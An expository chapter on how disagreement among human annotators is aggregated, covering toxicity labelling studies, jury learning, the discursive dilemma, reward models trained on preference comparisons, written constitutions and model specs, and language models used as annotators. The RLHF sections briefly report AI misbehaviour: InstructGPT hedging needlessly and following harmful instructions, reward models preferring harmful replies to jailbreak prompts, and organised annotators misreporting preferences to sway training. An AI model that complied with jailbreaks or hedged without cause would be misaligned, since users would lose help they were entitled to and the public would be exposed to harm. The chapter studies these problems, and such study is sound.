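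Both teams also compared their annotators' ratings with scores from Perspective API, a widely used commercial classifier for toxic comments. Sap and colleagues found that its scores for the prejudiced posts correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people low in them (0.17), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. In the international study, the classifier's scores matched ratings from Latin America and the Arab countries most closely and those from Oceania and the East Asian group least closely. Davani's team suspects that this reflects where companies recruit crowd workers. If so, North American websites that use the classifier may be applying a standard set largely by people in other regions.

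### Studies in which background predicted little

More recent work has often found that age, gender, race and education help very little in predicting how someone will label a text. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined five datasets in which 2,614 people gave 147,297 ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. They trained a language model to predict each person's rating from the text alone, from the text and those four attributes, or from the text and the annotator's ID number.

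The attributes improved the predictions a little, and the ID number improved them much more. Adding the attributes to the ID number brought no further gain. For people who were not in the model's training data, the attributes gave it almost no advantage over the text alone.

Orlikowski and colleagues found that the earlier gain came mainly from annotators with a unique combination of attributes. A pool of a few hundred people may contain only one Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, so that description identifies her individually. If the model had learned how older women judge politeness, its predictions should also have improved for older women it hadn't encountered before.

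*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) reports that rich combinations of attributes help substantially to explain annotators' answers, while single attributes do not. Belonging to several groups at once may affect how people answer. But a richer combination is also more likely to identify a single annotator, so the gain is good evidence about groups only if it also appears for new annotators.

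Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, suggest that studies may also conflict because some analyses treat every rating as independent, even when the same person gave many of them. In one dataset they reanalysed, 262 people gave 13,036 ratings of how offensive comments were, or about 50 each. Suppose that the pool contains ten people over 65, three of whom happen to rate everything harshly. An analysis that treats every rating as independent would count about 150 high ratings from older people and report an effect of age, although those high ratings came from only three people. Maurer's team gave each annotator a separate baseline, which prevents this mistake.

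With those baselines, no characteristic of the annotators had a clear effect by itself, although an earlier analysis of the same dataset had found such effects. No characteristic had a clear effect by itself in a second dataset, on hate speech, either. The wording of the comments mattered more. Some characteristics did matter in combination with the wording. For example, older annotators' ratings depended more on whether a comment contained hateful words. The method pushes small, uncertain estimates towards zero, so the characteristics may still have small effects by themselves. Across four datasets, Maurer and colleagues report that particular words and annotators' attitudes played a strong role, but the patterns varied a good deal between datasets.

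### Why the findings differ

Much of the conflict is only apparent, because groups can differ on average even when membership barely predicts an individual's rating. The widest regional gap in the international study was 0.39 points, between the Arab countries and Oceania. But ratings within those regions had standard deviations of 1.48 and 1.19, so the two sets of ratings overlap almost completely. In an equal mixture of the two, region would explain only about 2% of the variance. A study with thousands of participants can easily detect such a gap, but knowing someone's region would hardly improve a prediction of their rating. The gap could still matter to a network that labels millions of posts, since a classifier trained on one region's ratings would be consistently stricter than one trained on the other's.

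The choice of texts also affects how much of the variance in labels comes from the annotators. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributes 92% of the variance in sexism labels for tweets to differences between the tweets, leaving 8% for demographics and unexplained variation together. The international study selected half of its comments because they were likely to cause disagreement. This leaves fewer clear cases, which makes the comments more alike and increases the share of variance that comes from people. A small group can still differ greatly from everyone else without adding much to the total variance. In the sexism data, the odds of annotators from Africa calling a tweet sexist were about 6% of the comparison group's.

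*P1SCO* (2026) examined labels for the social dimensions of online posts and found modest differences between men and women, which were larger on Reddit and YouTube than on Instagram.

Annotators' attitudes towards the subject of a post tend to predict their labels better than broad demographic categories do. For the Ward 5 post, asking annotators whether they trust voting machines would probably be more useful than asking their age. A network that collects only age and gender could conclude that its annotators are interchangeable when they disagree about the subject of the post.

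### Error, ambiguity and conflicting values

Three annotators might disagree about whether the Ward 5 post should be removed for several reasons. One may have pressed the wrong button, or may have read "don't bother turning up" as sarcasm, which the text permits. It is also possible that all three understood the post, but one thinks voters should hear about suspected faults even if some then stay at home, while the others care more about turnout.

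A majority vote corrects errors well if the mistakes are independent, since two people are unlikely to press the wrong button on the same post. Disagreement caused by ambiguity requires more context or a clearer question. If annotators disagree about values, a vote shows only which view more of them hold, and more care or context may not lead them to agree.

Developers can investigate why annotators disagree. They can show people the same post again a week later, because someone who contradicts their own earlier answer has probably made a mistake or found the case very close. They can reveal the rest of the conversation and see whether the answers converge. They can also ask annotators for their reasons. None of these checks is conclusive, since someone can make the same mistake twice or have a considered view that is hard to put into words.

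Many developers treat all disagreement as error. Fleisig and colleagues cite interviews in which practitioners couldn't tell minority opinions from noise. The researchers trace some of the confusion to the word "bias", which in ordinary speech means prejudice. In statistics, an annotator is biased if their answers lie far from the value taken as correct, usually the group's average. Someone who recognises a coded insult that the others miss is biased in this sense, although the others made the mistake. Fleisig and colleagues also describe image labellers in Venezuela whose "errors" arose because some Spanish words cover a slightly different set of objects from their English translations.

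If a company removes annotators who often disagree with the majority, it may therefore remove some of its best-informed ones. Checking whether annotators agree with themselves over time catches careless work without penalising unusual opinions. The international study instead included five plainly inoffensive comments and excluded anyone who failed this check. This method works only where the researchers are willing to say there is a right answer.

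The text being labelled can explain some disagreement. Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, examined three datasets in which annotators had identified moral themes or values, such as fairness or honesty. Textual features such as complexity and emotional tone explained about 18% of the variation in disagreement for tweets, 10% for Reddit posts and 3% for written arguments. Annotators tended to disagree more about tweets and Reddit posts that were ironic, and less about those that included stories or personal experiences. The researchers suggest that the arguments left less room for ambiguity because they were better written and came with stricter guidelines. The datasets contained no information about the annotators, so the study couldn't show how much of the remaining disagreement came from their values.

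People's reports of whether they understood a text may be unreliable. The international study described in *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) let participants answer "I do not understand this message". People in North America, Western Europe and Oceania chose this answer about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in Sub-Saharan Africa. It seems unlikely that the Americans and Australians knew less English. They may have been more willing to admit that a comment puzzled them, in which case some of the confident ratings from other regions are guesses.

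### What majority votes and soft labels keep

Suppose 100 annotators, 60 from group A and 40 from group B, judge a post containing a joke about group B. Six people from A (10%) and 36 from B (90%) find it offensive, for a total of 42. A majority vote labels the post "not offensive", and the label doesn't show that 90% of group B objected.

If the dataset contains many such posts, A's view will determine the label of every one of them, and B will never win a vote even though the jokes are about its members. Fleisig and colleagues object that majority voting ignores differences in how well people understand a case and how much they stand to lose from the decision.

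Most projects can't afford 100 annotators per post, and with only three, the result depends heavily on who they are. If all three come from group A, the chance that they record "offensive" is under 3%, and if all three come from group B, it is over 97%. In either case, later readers of the dataset see a definite label.

A soft label would record 0.42 instead of "not offensive". To train a model on such labels, developers can use a loss that measures the distance between the annotators' answers and the model's prediction. Falk and Lapesa used the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a yes-or-no question, if p is the share of annotators who said yes and q is the model's probability of a yes, it equals

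p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

For the joke about B, the loss is zero if the model predicts 0.42 and about 0.35 if it predicts 0.10. Training on the majority label would push the prediction towards zero. In Falk and Lapesa's experiments, a model trained on soft labels reflected human disagreement better than one trained on majority votes.

But a soft label of 0.42 doesn't show who objected. If 25 people from A and 17 from B had found the post offensive, about 42% of each group, the label would be the same. The joke would then divide both groups in the same way, perhaps because it is ambiguous. Developers who want to treat the two posts differently need the individual answers and some information about who gave them. The same is true of reward models that learn from many people's comparisons.

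### Jury learning

A model can also learn to predict each annotator separately. It might learn, for example, that annotator 14 tolerates swearing but not jokes about religion, and apply this to a post that annotator 14 has never seen. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built a system in which developers choose which of these predicted annotators decide a case. It works as follows:

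1. The developer fills the seats of a jury, usually twelve, by describing who should sit in them, such as six women and six men, or four people who belong to the group a comment is about.
2. The system picks annotators from the dataset who fit the descriptions.
3. A model predicts how each of them would rate the new comment.
4. The system averages the predictions to get the jury's rating.
5. It repeats this with other annotators who fit the same descriptions, 100 times in the experiment, and returns the median rating.

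The prediction in step 3 resembles a film recommendation. The model combines representations of the comment, the annotator and the groups the annotator belongs to. A film service can usually use other viewers' ratings of the same film, but nobody has rated the new comment, so the model has to rely on how annotators rated similar comments.

The researchers used 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280 annotators. If a rating of 1 or more counts as toxic, two annotators disagreed about the same comment 35.9% of the time. An ordinary classifier's predictions differed from individual annotators' ratings by 0.90 points on average. A version of the new model given only the annotators' groups reduced this to 0.81, and the full version, which was also given information about the individuals, reduced it to 0.61. About two thirds of the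 improvement came from the information about individuals. Some of the improvement from groups may have come from combinations of groups that identify one person, as Orlikowski's team found.

The ordinary classifier was least accurate for Black annotators, with an average error of 1.12 compared with 0.83 for Asian annotators. The full model reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.62. It also predicted the average rating of ten actual annotators more accurately, with an error of 0.27 compared with 0.41 for the ordinary classifier. This is a practical reason to keep individual answers even if a developer only wants the average.

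Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries for an imaginary platform, and analysed 16 of the designs. In the original dataset, 74% of the annotators were white. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members. Most of the moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and ten said they prioritised groups that the sample comments targeted.

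On average, these juries reversed 13.6% of the ordinary classifier's verdicts on whether a comment was toxic. Annotators had disagreed more about the comments whose verdict changed (46.4% of annotator pairs) than about the others (37.2%). The 13.6% probably overstates the effect of choosing different jurors, because the comparison also changed the model. Running the new model with a jury that matched the original pool would have separated the two effects.

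The system can also search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. In the earlier example, a jury of seven people from A and five from B would have an average of 5.2 members who object (7 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.9), so it would leave the joke up. Giving one of A's seats to B produces an even split, and giving B two seats raises the average to 6.8, a majority. Someone whose post was removed could use this kind of result to argue that the verdict depended on two seats.

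### Voting on features or voting on verdicts

Even a fixed jury can reach opposite verdicts if it votes on different questions. Take the network's rule against posts that threaten someone, insult a religious group or discourage voting. Three annotators read a long post, and each sees a different one of the banned features:

| | Threat? | Religious insult? | Discourages voting? | Violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
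| Annotator 1 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Annotator 2 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Annotator 3 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | no | no | no | yes |

If the annotators each apply the rule and vote on the verdict, they find a violation three to zero. If they instead vote on each feature and a program applies the rule to the results, every feature is rejected two to one and the post stays up, even though no annotator has contradicted themselves or misapplied the rule.

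The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit studied this problem, known as the *discursive dilemma*. The example of Ana's promise had the same structure, except that she had done wrong only if everything on a list was true, while here any one feature is enough. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no voting procedure can accept any consistent set of opinions from each voter, count all voters equally, decide every question by the same rule using only the votes on that question, and always produce a complete and consistent set of answers. Voting on the features fails the third condition, because the program computes the verdict without a vote on it. Voting only on the verdict fails the fourth, because the group never decides which features the post has.

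Which order is better depends partly on why the annotators disagree. Suppose the post contains none of the features, and each annotator ticks each absent feature by mistake 5% of the time. Voting on verdicts then gives a false positive in 5.5% of cases. Voting on features gives one in only 2.2%, because two annotators have to wrongly tick the same feature. However, voting on features is slightly more likely to miss a real violation. If the post contains one banned feature and each annotator overlooks it 30% of the time, voting on features catches the violation in 79% of cases, compared with 82% for voting on verdicts.

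The unanimous verdict deserves more weight if each annotator knows something the others don't. For example, the first might recognise a gang's coded threat, the second might know an obscure religious insult, and the third might live in Ward 5. Voting on features would then discard what each of them knows. Letting the three share their knowledge before they vote would be better still, but it takes time, and many projects have annotators work separately.

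The order also matters to the person who wrote the post. If annotators vote on verdicts, the network can tell the writer that everyone found a violation but can't name a feature that most annotators saw. Voting on features ensures that any removal comes with a reason that a majority accepted. This is a strong argument for voting on features when a penalty can be appealed, or at least for reviewing cases where annotators agree on the verdict but not on the reasons.

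### The case for keeping disagreement

*Perspectivism* is the view that differences between annotators' answers are useful information that a dataset should keep. Its supporters argue that some questions have no single correct answer, that people with relevant experience are often in the minority, and that models trained on individual answers predict people's answers better. Keeping individual answers also has a practical advantage, because users can still compute a majority label from them but could not recover them from the majority label alone.

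One objection to preserving disagreement is that a platform must still decide whether to remove the Ward 5 post, even when 42% of annotators object to it. Fleisig and colleagues accept that models typically produce a single output and that the field has few ways to judge its quality other than comparing it with the average label. They reply that people in free societies disagree about important questions and still find fair terms for living together. A platform can keep the disagreement in its data and adopt a public rule for acting on it, such as removing posts that most annotators object to and sending divisive ones to a human moderator. It can also use milder measures, such as a warning notice. This preserves the disagreement in the data but leaves open what the rule should be, and people who disagree with a decision will still have to live with it.

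Letting each user choose their own filter could avoid the problem for swearing, since the person who sees the post is usually the one it bothers. It works badly for the Ward 5 post, because the people who believe the claim are the least likely to filter it out, and any drop in turnout it causes affects everyone in the ward. Fleisig's team warns that personalisation can reinforce misinformation that a user already believes.

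Perspectivism also risks preserving prejudice. The study of racist beliefs found that some people rated prejudiced posts as less racist, partly, it seems, because they shared the prejudice. Few developers would want a hate speech classifier to give those ratings equal weight. Fleisig and colleagues reply that developers should state how much disagreement they will accept. For a picture of a painted bird, for example, "bird" and "painting" are both reasonable labels and "cat" isn't. The limit is harder to set for racism or election claims, because much of the original dispute is about which answers are reasonable. Still, developers who keep every answer can publish their limit and change it later, whereas a majority vote discards the minority's answers whether they are prejudiced or well informed.

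Groups aren't uniform either. In the pool of 100, 4 people from B did not find the joke offensive and 6 from A did. A developer who assumes that a member of B finds the joke offensive because most of B does commits the *ecological fallacy*, the error of inferring an individual's characteristics from those of a group. Jury learning reduces this risk by predicting individuals' judgements, drawing many juries and showing how each juror compares with the rest of their group. It also rejects juror descriptions that too few annotators fit. But developers still choose jurors by group, and the evidence from Orlikowski's team suggests that age, gender, race and education often predict a person's judgements poorly. Choosing jurors by relevant knowledge or attitudes would make more sense for many tasks, though most datasets don't record them.

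The most serious objection is that choosing the jury is itself a normative choice. For the joke about group B, almost any result is available to someone who can pick the procedure:

| Procedure | Share who object | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of all 100 annotators | 42% | not offensive |
| Equal weight for each group | 50% | tie |
| Jury of 5 from A and 7 from B | 57% on average | offensive |
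| Majority required in both groups | 10% of A, 90% of B | not offensive |

Gordon and colleagues concede that if a developer selects racist jurors, the resulting model will be racist. They reply that every classifier already has a jury. For an ordinary toxicity classifier, the jury is the people who happened to sign up for the labelling work, and nobody had to justify who was on it. They propose that organisations publish the composition of their juries and let outsiders challenge it, as lawyers in the United States can object when the other side excludes jurors for impermissible reasons such as race.

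That argument is a good reply to the claim that majority voting is neutral, but it doesn't show which jury is right. Publishing the choice of jury makes it easier to criticise, but critics still need a standard, such as giving more weight to the people a decision affects most or to those who know most about the subject. Different tasks seem to call for different standards. If the question is whether a joke demeans group B, there is a good case for giving B's members extra seats on the jury. If the question is whether a post gives the wrong election date, annotators' backgrounds shouldn't change the answer, and the network needs careful annotators who check the date.

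Jury learning only averages predictions of what people would have said alone, whereas real jurors hear the arguments, talk to each other and sometimes change their minds. The annotators may not know that a model is predicting their opinions about posts they have never seen, and the system needs private details about them, such as their race or politics, that could leak. Gordon and colleagues also warn that a platform could use the jury to avoid blame for its decisions, and they hold that the organisation that deploys the classifier remains responsible. Whoever wrote the Ward 5 post should therefore be able to appeal to someone at the network, since none of the twelve predicted jurors has read it.

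## Training language models on comparisons and written principles

So far the annotators have judged posts that someone else wrote. A chatbot writes its own text, so its developers need a standard for replies that don't exist yet, such as its answer to a voter who asks whether the Ward 5 story is true. The labels "violation" and "no violation" help little here, because most possible replies break no rule, yet some are much better than others. Scores out of ten are hard to compare, since one annotator's 6 may be another's 8. But most people can read two replies and say which they prefer, and developers have built much of the standard for chatbots from such choices.

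### From a choice between two replies to a score

Developers call the method *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. It works as follows:

1. The language model writes two or more replies to the same question, and an annotator picks the better one. Reply A might be "No, that story is false." Reply B might be "One machine in Ward 5 recorded votes wrongly last year, and officials replaced it. Polls are open until eight."
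2. Developers fit a reward model r, which gives each reply a number, so that the numbers predict the annotators' choices.
3. The language model answers new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The usual formula for step 2 is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the predicted chance that an annotator picks A is σ(1), or 73%. The loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31, if the annotator picks A, and −ln 0.27, about 1.31, if the annotator picks B. Both the prediction and the loss depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would change neither. The rewards therefore rank replies but don't measure whether any of them is good.

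In step 3, developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the language model drifts far from where it started. They do this because the reward model was trained on a limited set of replies and may give high scores to strange text that no annotator saw.

### InstructGPT's forty contractors

The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write sample answers and rank the model's replies. A contractor ranked between four and nine replies at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons. The reward model's training set covered about 33,000 prompts.

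The researchers used their own judgements to select the contractors. They first labelled some prompts and replies themselves, then favoured candidates who agreed with them at least 75% of the time, both on which texts were sensitive and on which replies were better. They also marked candidates' answers to delicate prompts out of seven.

The screened contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time. A separate group from the same agencies, who took no screening test, agreed 77% of the time and preferred InstructGPT's answers at about the same rate. Screening may have mattered less to these results than what the two groups had in common, such as the instructions and the kind of person who takes this work.

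For InstructGPT, researchers told the contractors who labelled training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. They reversed the order for the final tests because they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness. They explained that training a model to refuse requests would have required difficult design decisions, which they left for later. As a result, InstructGPT usually followed harmful instructions too. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic output than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

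The researchers also dropped a question about whether a reply was "potentially harmful", because contractors had to speculate about how someone might use the reply. They asked instead whether the reply denigrated a protected group, contained violent content and so on. This replaced a normative label with several more factual ones, which carried the risk that Balagopalan's group later measured.

Ouyang and colleagues are unusually frank about whose preferences the model learned. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts, and the first names on the customer waiting list came from OpenAI's employees. The researchers don't claim that any of these people were the right source of preferences.

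The training worked well by the contractors' own standard, since they preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. In a separate test, reward models predicted 72% of the choices made by contractors whose labels they were trained on and 70% of those made by other contractors, which is close to how often the contractors agreed with one another.

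### What a comparison leaves out

A comparison doesn't record why the annotator chose one reply. Someone who picks reply B about Ward 5 may like its candour about last year's fault, its practical detail or just its length. The reward model can use any feature that helps predict the choices. OpenAI had told its contractors to reward humility about what one can know, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged so much. For example, when asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately.

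A comparison also does not record how much better the chosen reply was. If a share p of annotators prefer A to B, and these are the only two replies, the best-fitting reward gap is ln(p / (1 − p)). When 90% prefer A only slightly, the gap is 2.2. When half prefer A because they think it is excellent and half prefer B because they think A is dangerous, the gap is zero. The gap therefore measures how one-sided the vote was, but developers use it as if it measured quality.

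Comparisons also don't record the annotator's circumstances. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions and learns from its users' preferences. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. If 80% of users each lose 1 point of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant, and the other 20% each gain 20, the average gain is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points per user. Yet 80% of the comparisons favour leaving the grant out.

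Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only the outcomes of comparisons can always recover which answer has the highest average benefit, even with more data. Such a method can recover it in some cases, for instance when people's individual tastes vary around the average in the same way for every answer. They also warn against simply giving more weight to strong feelings, since serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

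### How training adds up people who disagree

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects annotators' choices but isn't given to the reward model, such as income, mood or the guideline an annotator was using. They prove that the training in step 2 combines these hidden differences using the *Borda count*, a rule from voting theory that scores each answer by its average share of wins against the other answers.

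Suppose there are three replies to the question about Ward 5. A is the flat denial, B is the fuller account, and C is the same as B but with the wrong closing time. Sixty percent of the annotators want a short, clear answer and rank A over B over C. The other 40% distrust flat denials and rank B over C over A.

| Reply | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Average | Fitted reward |
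|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | −1.24 |

A would win a head-to-head vote against each rival by 60 to 40. But B has the highest average and therefore the highest reward, so training would push the chatbot towards B.

This happens because training raises a reply's reward whenever the reply wins more often than the reward model predicts, and lowers it whenever the reply wins less often. The rewards stop changing when each reply's predicted average win rate equals its actual average, an equation that *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) sets out. A higher reward always means a higher predicted average, so the rewards must fall in the same order as the actual averages. But one number per reply can't reproduce all three results. With the rewards in the table, the model predicts that only 42%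 of annotators prefer A to B, when 60% do.

There is a decent case for B. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* points out that the Borda count favours compromises over answers that split people. In the example, 40% rank A last and nobody ranks B last. If A is a flat denial that a large minority would disbelieve, then B, the majority's second choice, might be the better reply.

The influence of C, which nobody ranks first, is harder to defend. Without C, A wins by 60 to 40. C is only a faulty copy of B, and B gains from its presence because everyone prefers B to C. In an election, somebody has to nominate C. Here the language model writes the candidates, so a model that tends to produce slightly flawed versions of B would raise B's score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) mentions a related mismatch with elections, in that there are far too many possible outputs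 to list and the model changes while developers collect the data.

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that the fitted rewards also depend on which comparisons the dataset contains. If nobody in the example compared A with C, the fitted order would be A, B, C, even though nobody's opinion had changed. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any reply any score.

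Annotators who understand the rule can exploit it by misreporting their preferences. Those who want A could claim to prefer C to B, and if a little over a third of them did so, B's average would drop below 0.6 and A would come first. This weakness, which Siththaranjan and colleagues take from the literature on voting, is probably minor with hired contractors, who gain nothing from the result. It would matter more if a chatbot learned from the public's clicks and an organised group cared about its answers on Ward 5.

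To limit costs, most of InstructGPT's comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that training does follow the majority on every pair when each pair has only one label, but that majority is just one annotator's choice. If a different annotator, picked at random, judged each of the three pairs in the example, A would win both of its comparisons 36% of the time and B would win both of its own 40% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels would form a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A.

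Real reward models compute scores from a reply's features, so they can't set each reply's score independently. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a proof that, when rewards are a simple weighted sum of features, the usual training can rank one option above another even if every voter prefers the second. The proof relies on a contrived case in which the two options are almost identical, so it shows that the method doesn't guarantee against such reversals, but not that they are common.

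Developers can choose alternatives to the Borda count. *Differential Voting* (2026) constructs loss functions that correspond to other voting rules. The choice of loss function can therefore decide whether the chatbot gives reply A or reply B.

### Two standards in one dataset

Sometimes the hidden context is the guideline itself. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Half the comparisons recorded which reply was more helpful and honest, and the other half recorded which was more harmless. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested the models on *jailbreaks*, prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer.

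| Training data | Preferred the harmful reply to a jailbreak | Picked the more helpful reply to an ordinary question |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52% | 73% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 4% | 50% |
| Both | 25% | 68% |

The model trained only on harmlessness was safe but judged helpfulness no better than chance. The combined model averaged the standards of helpfulness and harmlessness, which conflict on jailbreak prompts, and it preferred the harmful reply a quarter of the time.

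The researchers' remedy was a reward model that gives each reply a range of scores. A reply that does well by one standard and badly by the other gets a wide range. When they judged each reply by a score near the bottom of its range, the better of their two versions ranked the harmful reply higher in only 13% of cases, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%. This method comes close to judging each reply by the standard on which it does worst. That makes sense for instructions on building a weapon, but for the Ward 5 question it might rule out every reply that some annotators dislike, including both A and B.

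### Written principles

A developer who knows that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict could also write down which one takes priority. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic took a step in this direction in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They gave a language model a short list of principles, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful response. The model criticised its own answers against a principle and rewrote them, and the researchers trained it on the rewritten versions. A model then chose which of two answers better fitted a principle, and the researchers trained a reward model on those choices. The three steps from the start of this section stayed the same, except that a language model replaced the annotator for judgements of harm.

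People still supplied much of the standard. The researchers chose the principles, largely for convenience, and human annotators made the helpfulness comparisons. The language model could apply the word "harmful" only because it had learned from human writing how people use it. A principle replaces many separate labels because the model already reproduces many human judgements.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, drafted a constitution with public input. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules and voted on one another's proposals online. The organisers removed irrelevant and duplicate proposals, kept those with wide support, merged similar ones and rewrote them in the form needed for training. They then trained a small model on the result and compared it with one trained on Anthropic's own principles. The public supplied the content, but the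 staff decided what counted as a duplicate and how much support was enough. Someone who designs a jury makes the same kinds of choices.

OpenAI's staff write its equivalent, the Model Spec, which first appeared in May 2024. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a major revision that drew on outside feedback and the company's own research. It also mentions pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed the behaviour of OpenAI's models and proposed rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the document the company's formal framework for model behaviour and says people outside the company can read, understand and help to shape it.

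In August 2025, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* reported a larger exercise, a survey of over 1,000 people around the world about how the company's models should behave. Their views largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI changed the document in response to some of the disagreements. The survey was advisory, since OpenAI chose the questions and decided which disagreements justified a change. A sample of this size also provides little information about small groups. If 1,000 people came in equal numbers from 20 countries, each country would have only 50 respondents, and 80% agreement overall could hide a country where most people objected.

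Anthropic published a new constitution on 21 January 2026. The original dated from May 2023, and Claude had struggled to apply its instructions to situations they didn't mention, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, describes the change as a move away from a simple list of principles. Mor, Abend and colleagues note in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the new text gives reasons for its values, runs to 84 pages and is written primarily for Claude. The constitution still contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping with biological weapons.

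The change resembles giving labellers fewer detailed rules and more discretion. The reasons should help Claude with unforeseen cases, but outsiders will find it harder to show that a reply broke a particular clause.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five people as authors, along with "several Claude models" and many other contributors, and acknowledges outside reviewers. Anthropic uses the text to produce training examples and to rank responses, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026). Human judgement therefore enters when the authors write the text, when reviewers criticise it and when staff check whether the training had the intended effect. It also enters less visibly through the Claude models' contributions, which earlier human labels and principles had shaped.

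### Where principles conflict or run out

Principles could replace labels completely only if a careful reader could decide any case from the document alone. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested how far the Model Spec, then the only detailed public document of its kind, meets this condition. They began with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew pairs of them at random, and had language models write requests that put the two values in conflict. In one request, a manager who must address the board in 30 minutes wants a paragraph saying that moving to cloud computing will *definitely* cut costs by 50%, with no caveats.

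Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. The researchers scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6, and measured disagreement by the spread of the scores. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

Three of the twelve models then also graded answers from five OpenAI models. Each grader read the whole Model Spec and judged whether the answers complied with it, and the majority verdict counted. All five OpenAI models failed to comply on 1.1% of a random sample of the requests. The figure was 9.7% for requests where the OpenAI models disagreed most and 0.7% where they disagreed least.

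Zhang and colleagues reason that if five models give very different answers and all of them fail, the document may be at fault. In such cases, they found principles that contradicted each other. They also found cases where very different answers all passed, so the document did not help in choosing between them. *Mind the Gap* (2026) concludes that annotators and training algorithms have to settle such cases themselves, which gives them considerable discretion in ranking answers.

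These requests were designed to be hard, so the figures don't show how often ordinary users run into a conflict. All five models passed on 76% of the random sample, but even that sample consisted of requests in which values conflict. The graders may also have been wrong. Each pair of graders agreed about 70% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, and much of their disagreement came from interpreting the same principles differently. In the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, crowd workers with a detailed guideline reached a kappa of 0.78, though on a much narrower question.

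The result depends heavily on the rule for combining the graders' verdicts. If a single grader's objection is enough to fail an answer, the share of high-disagreement requests on which all five models fail rises from 9.7% to 49.4%. So even with a written specification and no human annotators, somebody has to choose an aggregation rule.

### Language models as annotators

A model grader can apply a written principle a million times for the price of a few human labels. The low cost also leads social scientists to use language models to label speeches, posts and news reports. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often such labelling leads to a wrong conclusion. "Hacking" here means reaching a false finding through one's choice of model, prompt or settings, whether by accident or on purpose.

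The researchers collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets that already had human labels. They wrote or gathered 199 prompts and used 18 language models to produce 13 million labels. They tested 2,361 hypotheses that a researcher might care about, for instance that British Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour manifestos. For each hypothesis, they ran the same statistical test on the human labels and on each set of model labels, and counted how often the conclusions differed.

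Labels from GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the test, showed a significant difference in 26% of the cases where human labels showed none. Where human labels did show a difference, the model's labels missed it in 32% of cases and reversed its direction in another 4%. The researchers average the error rates for these two groups to get an overall risk of about 31% ((26.3 + 31.7 + 4.3) / 2). The smallest models had a risk of about 50%. Risk also varied by task, from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some tasks on political ideology, factual accuracy and the framing of issues.

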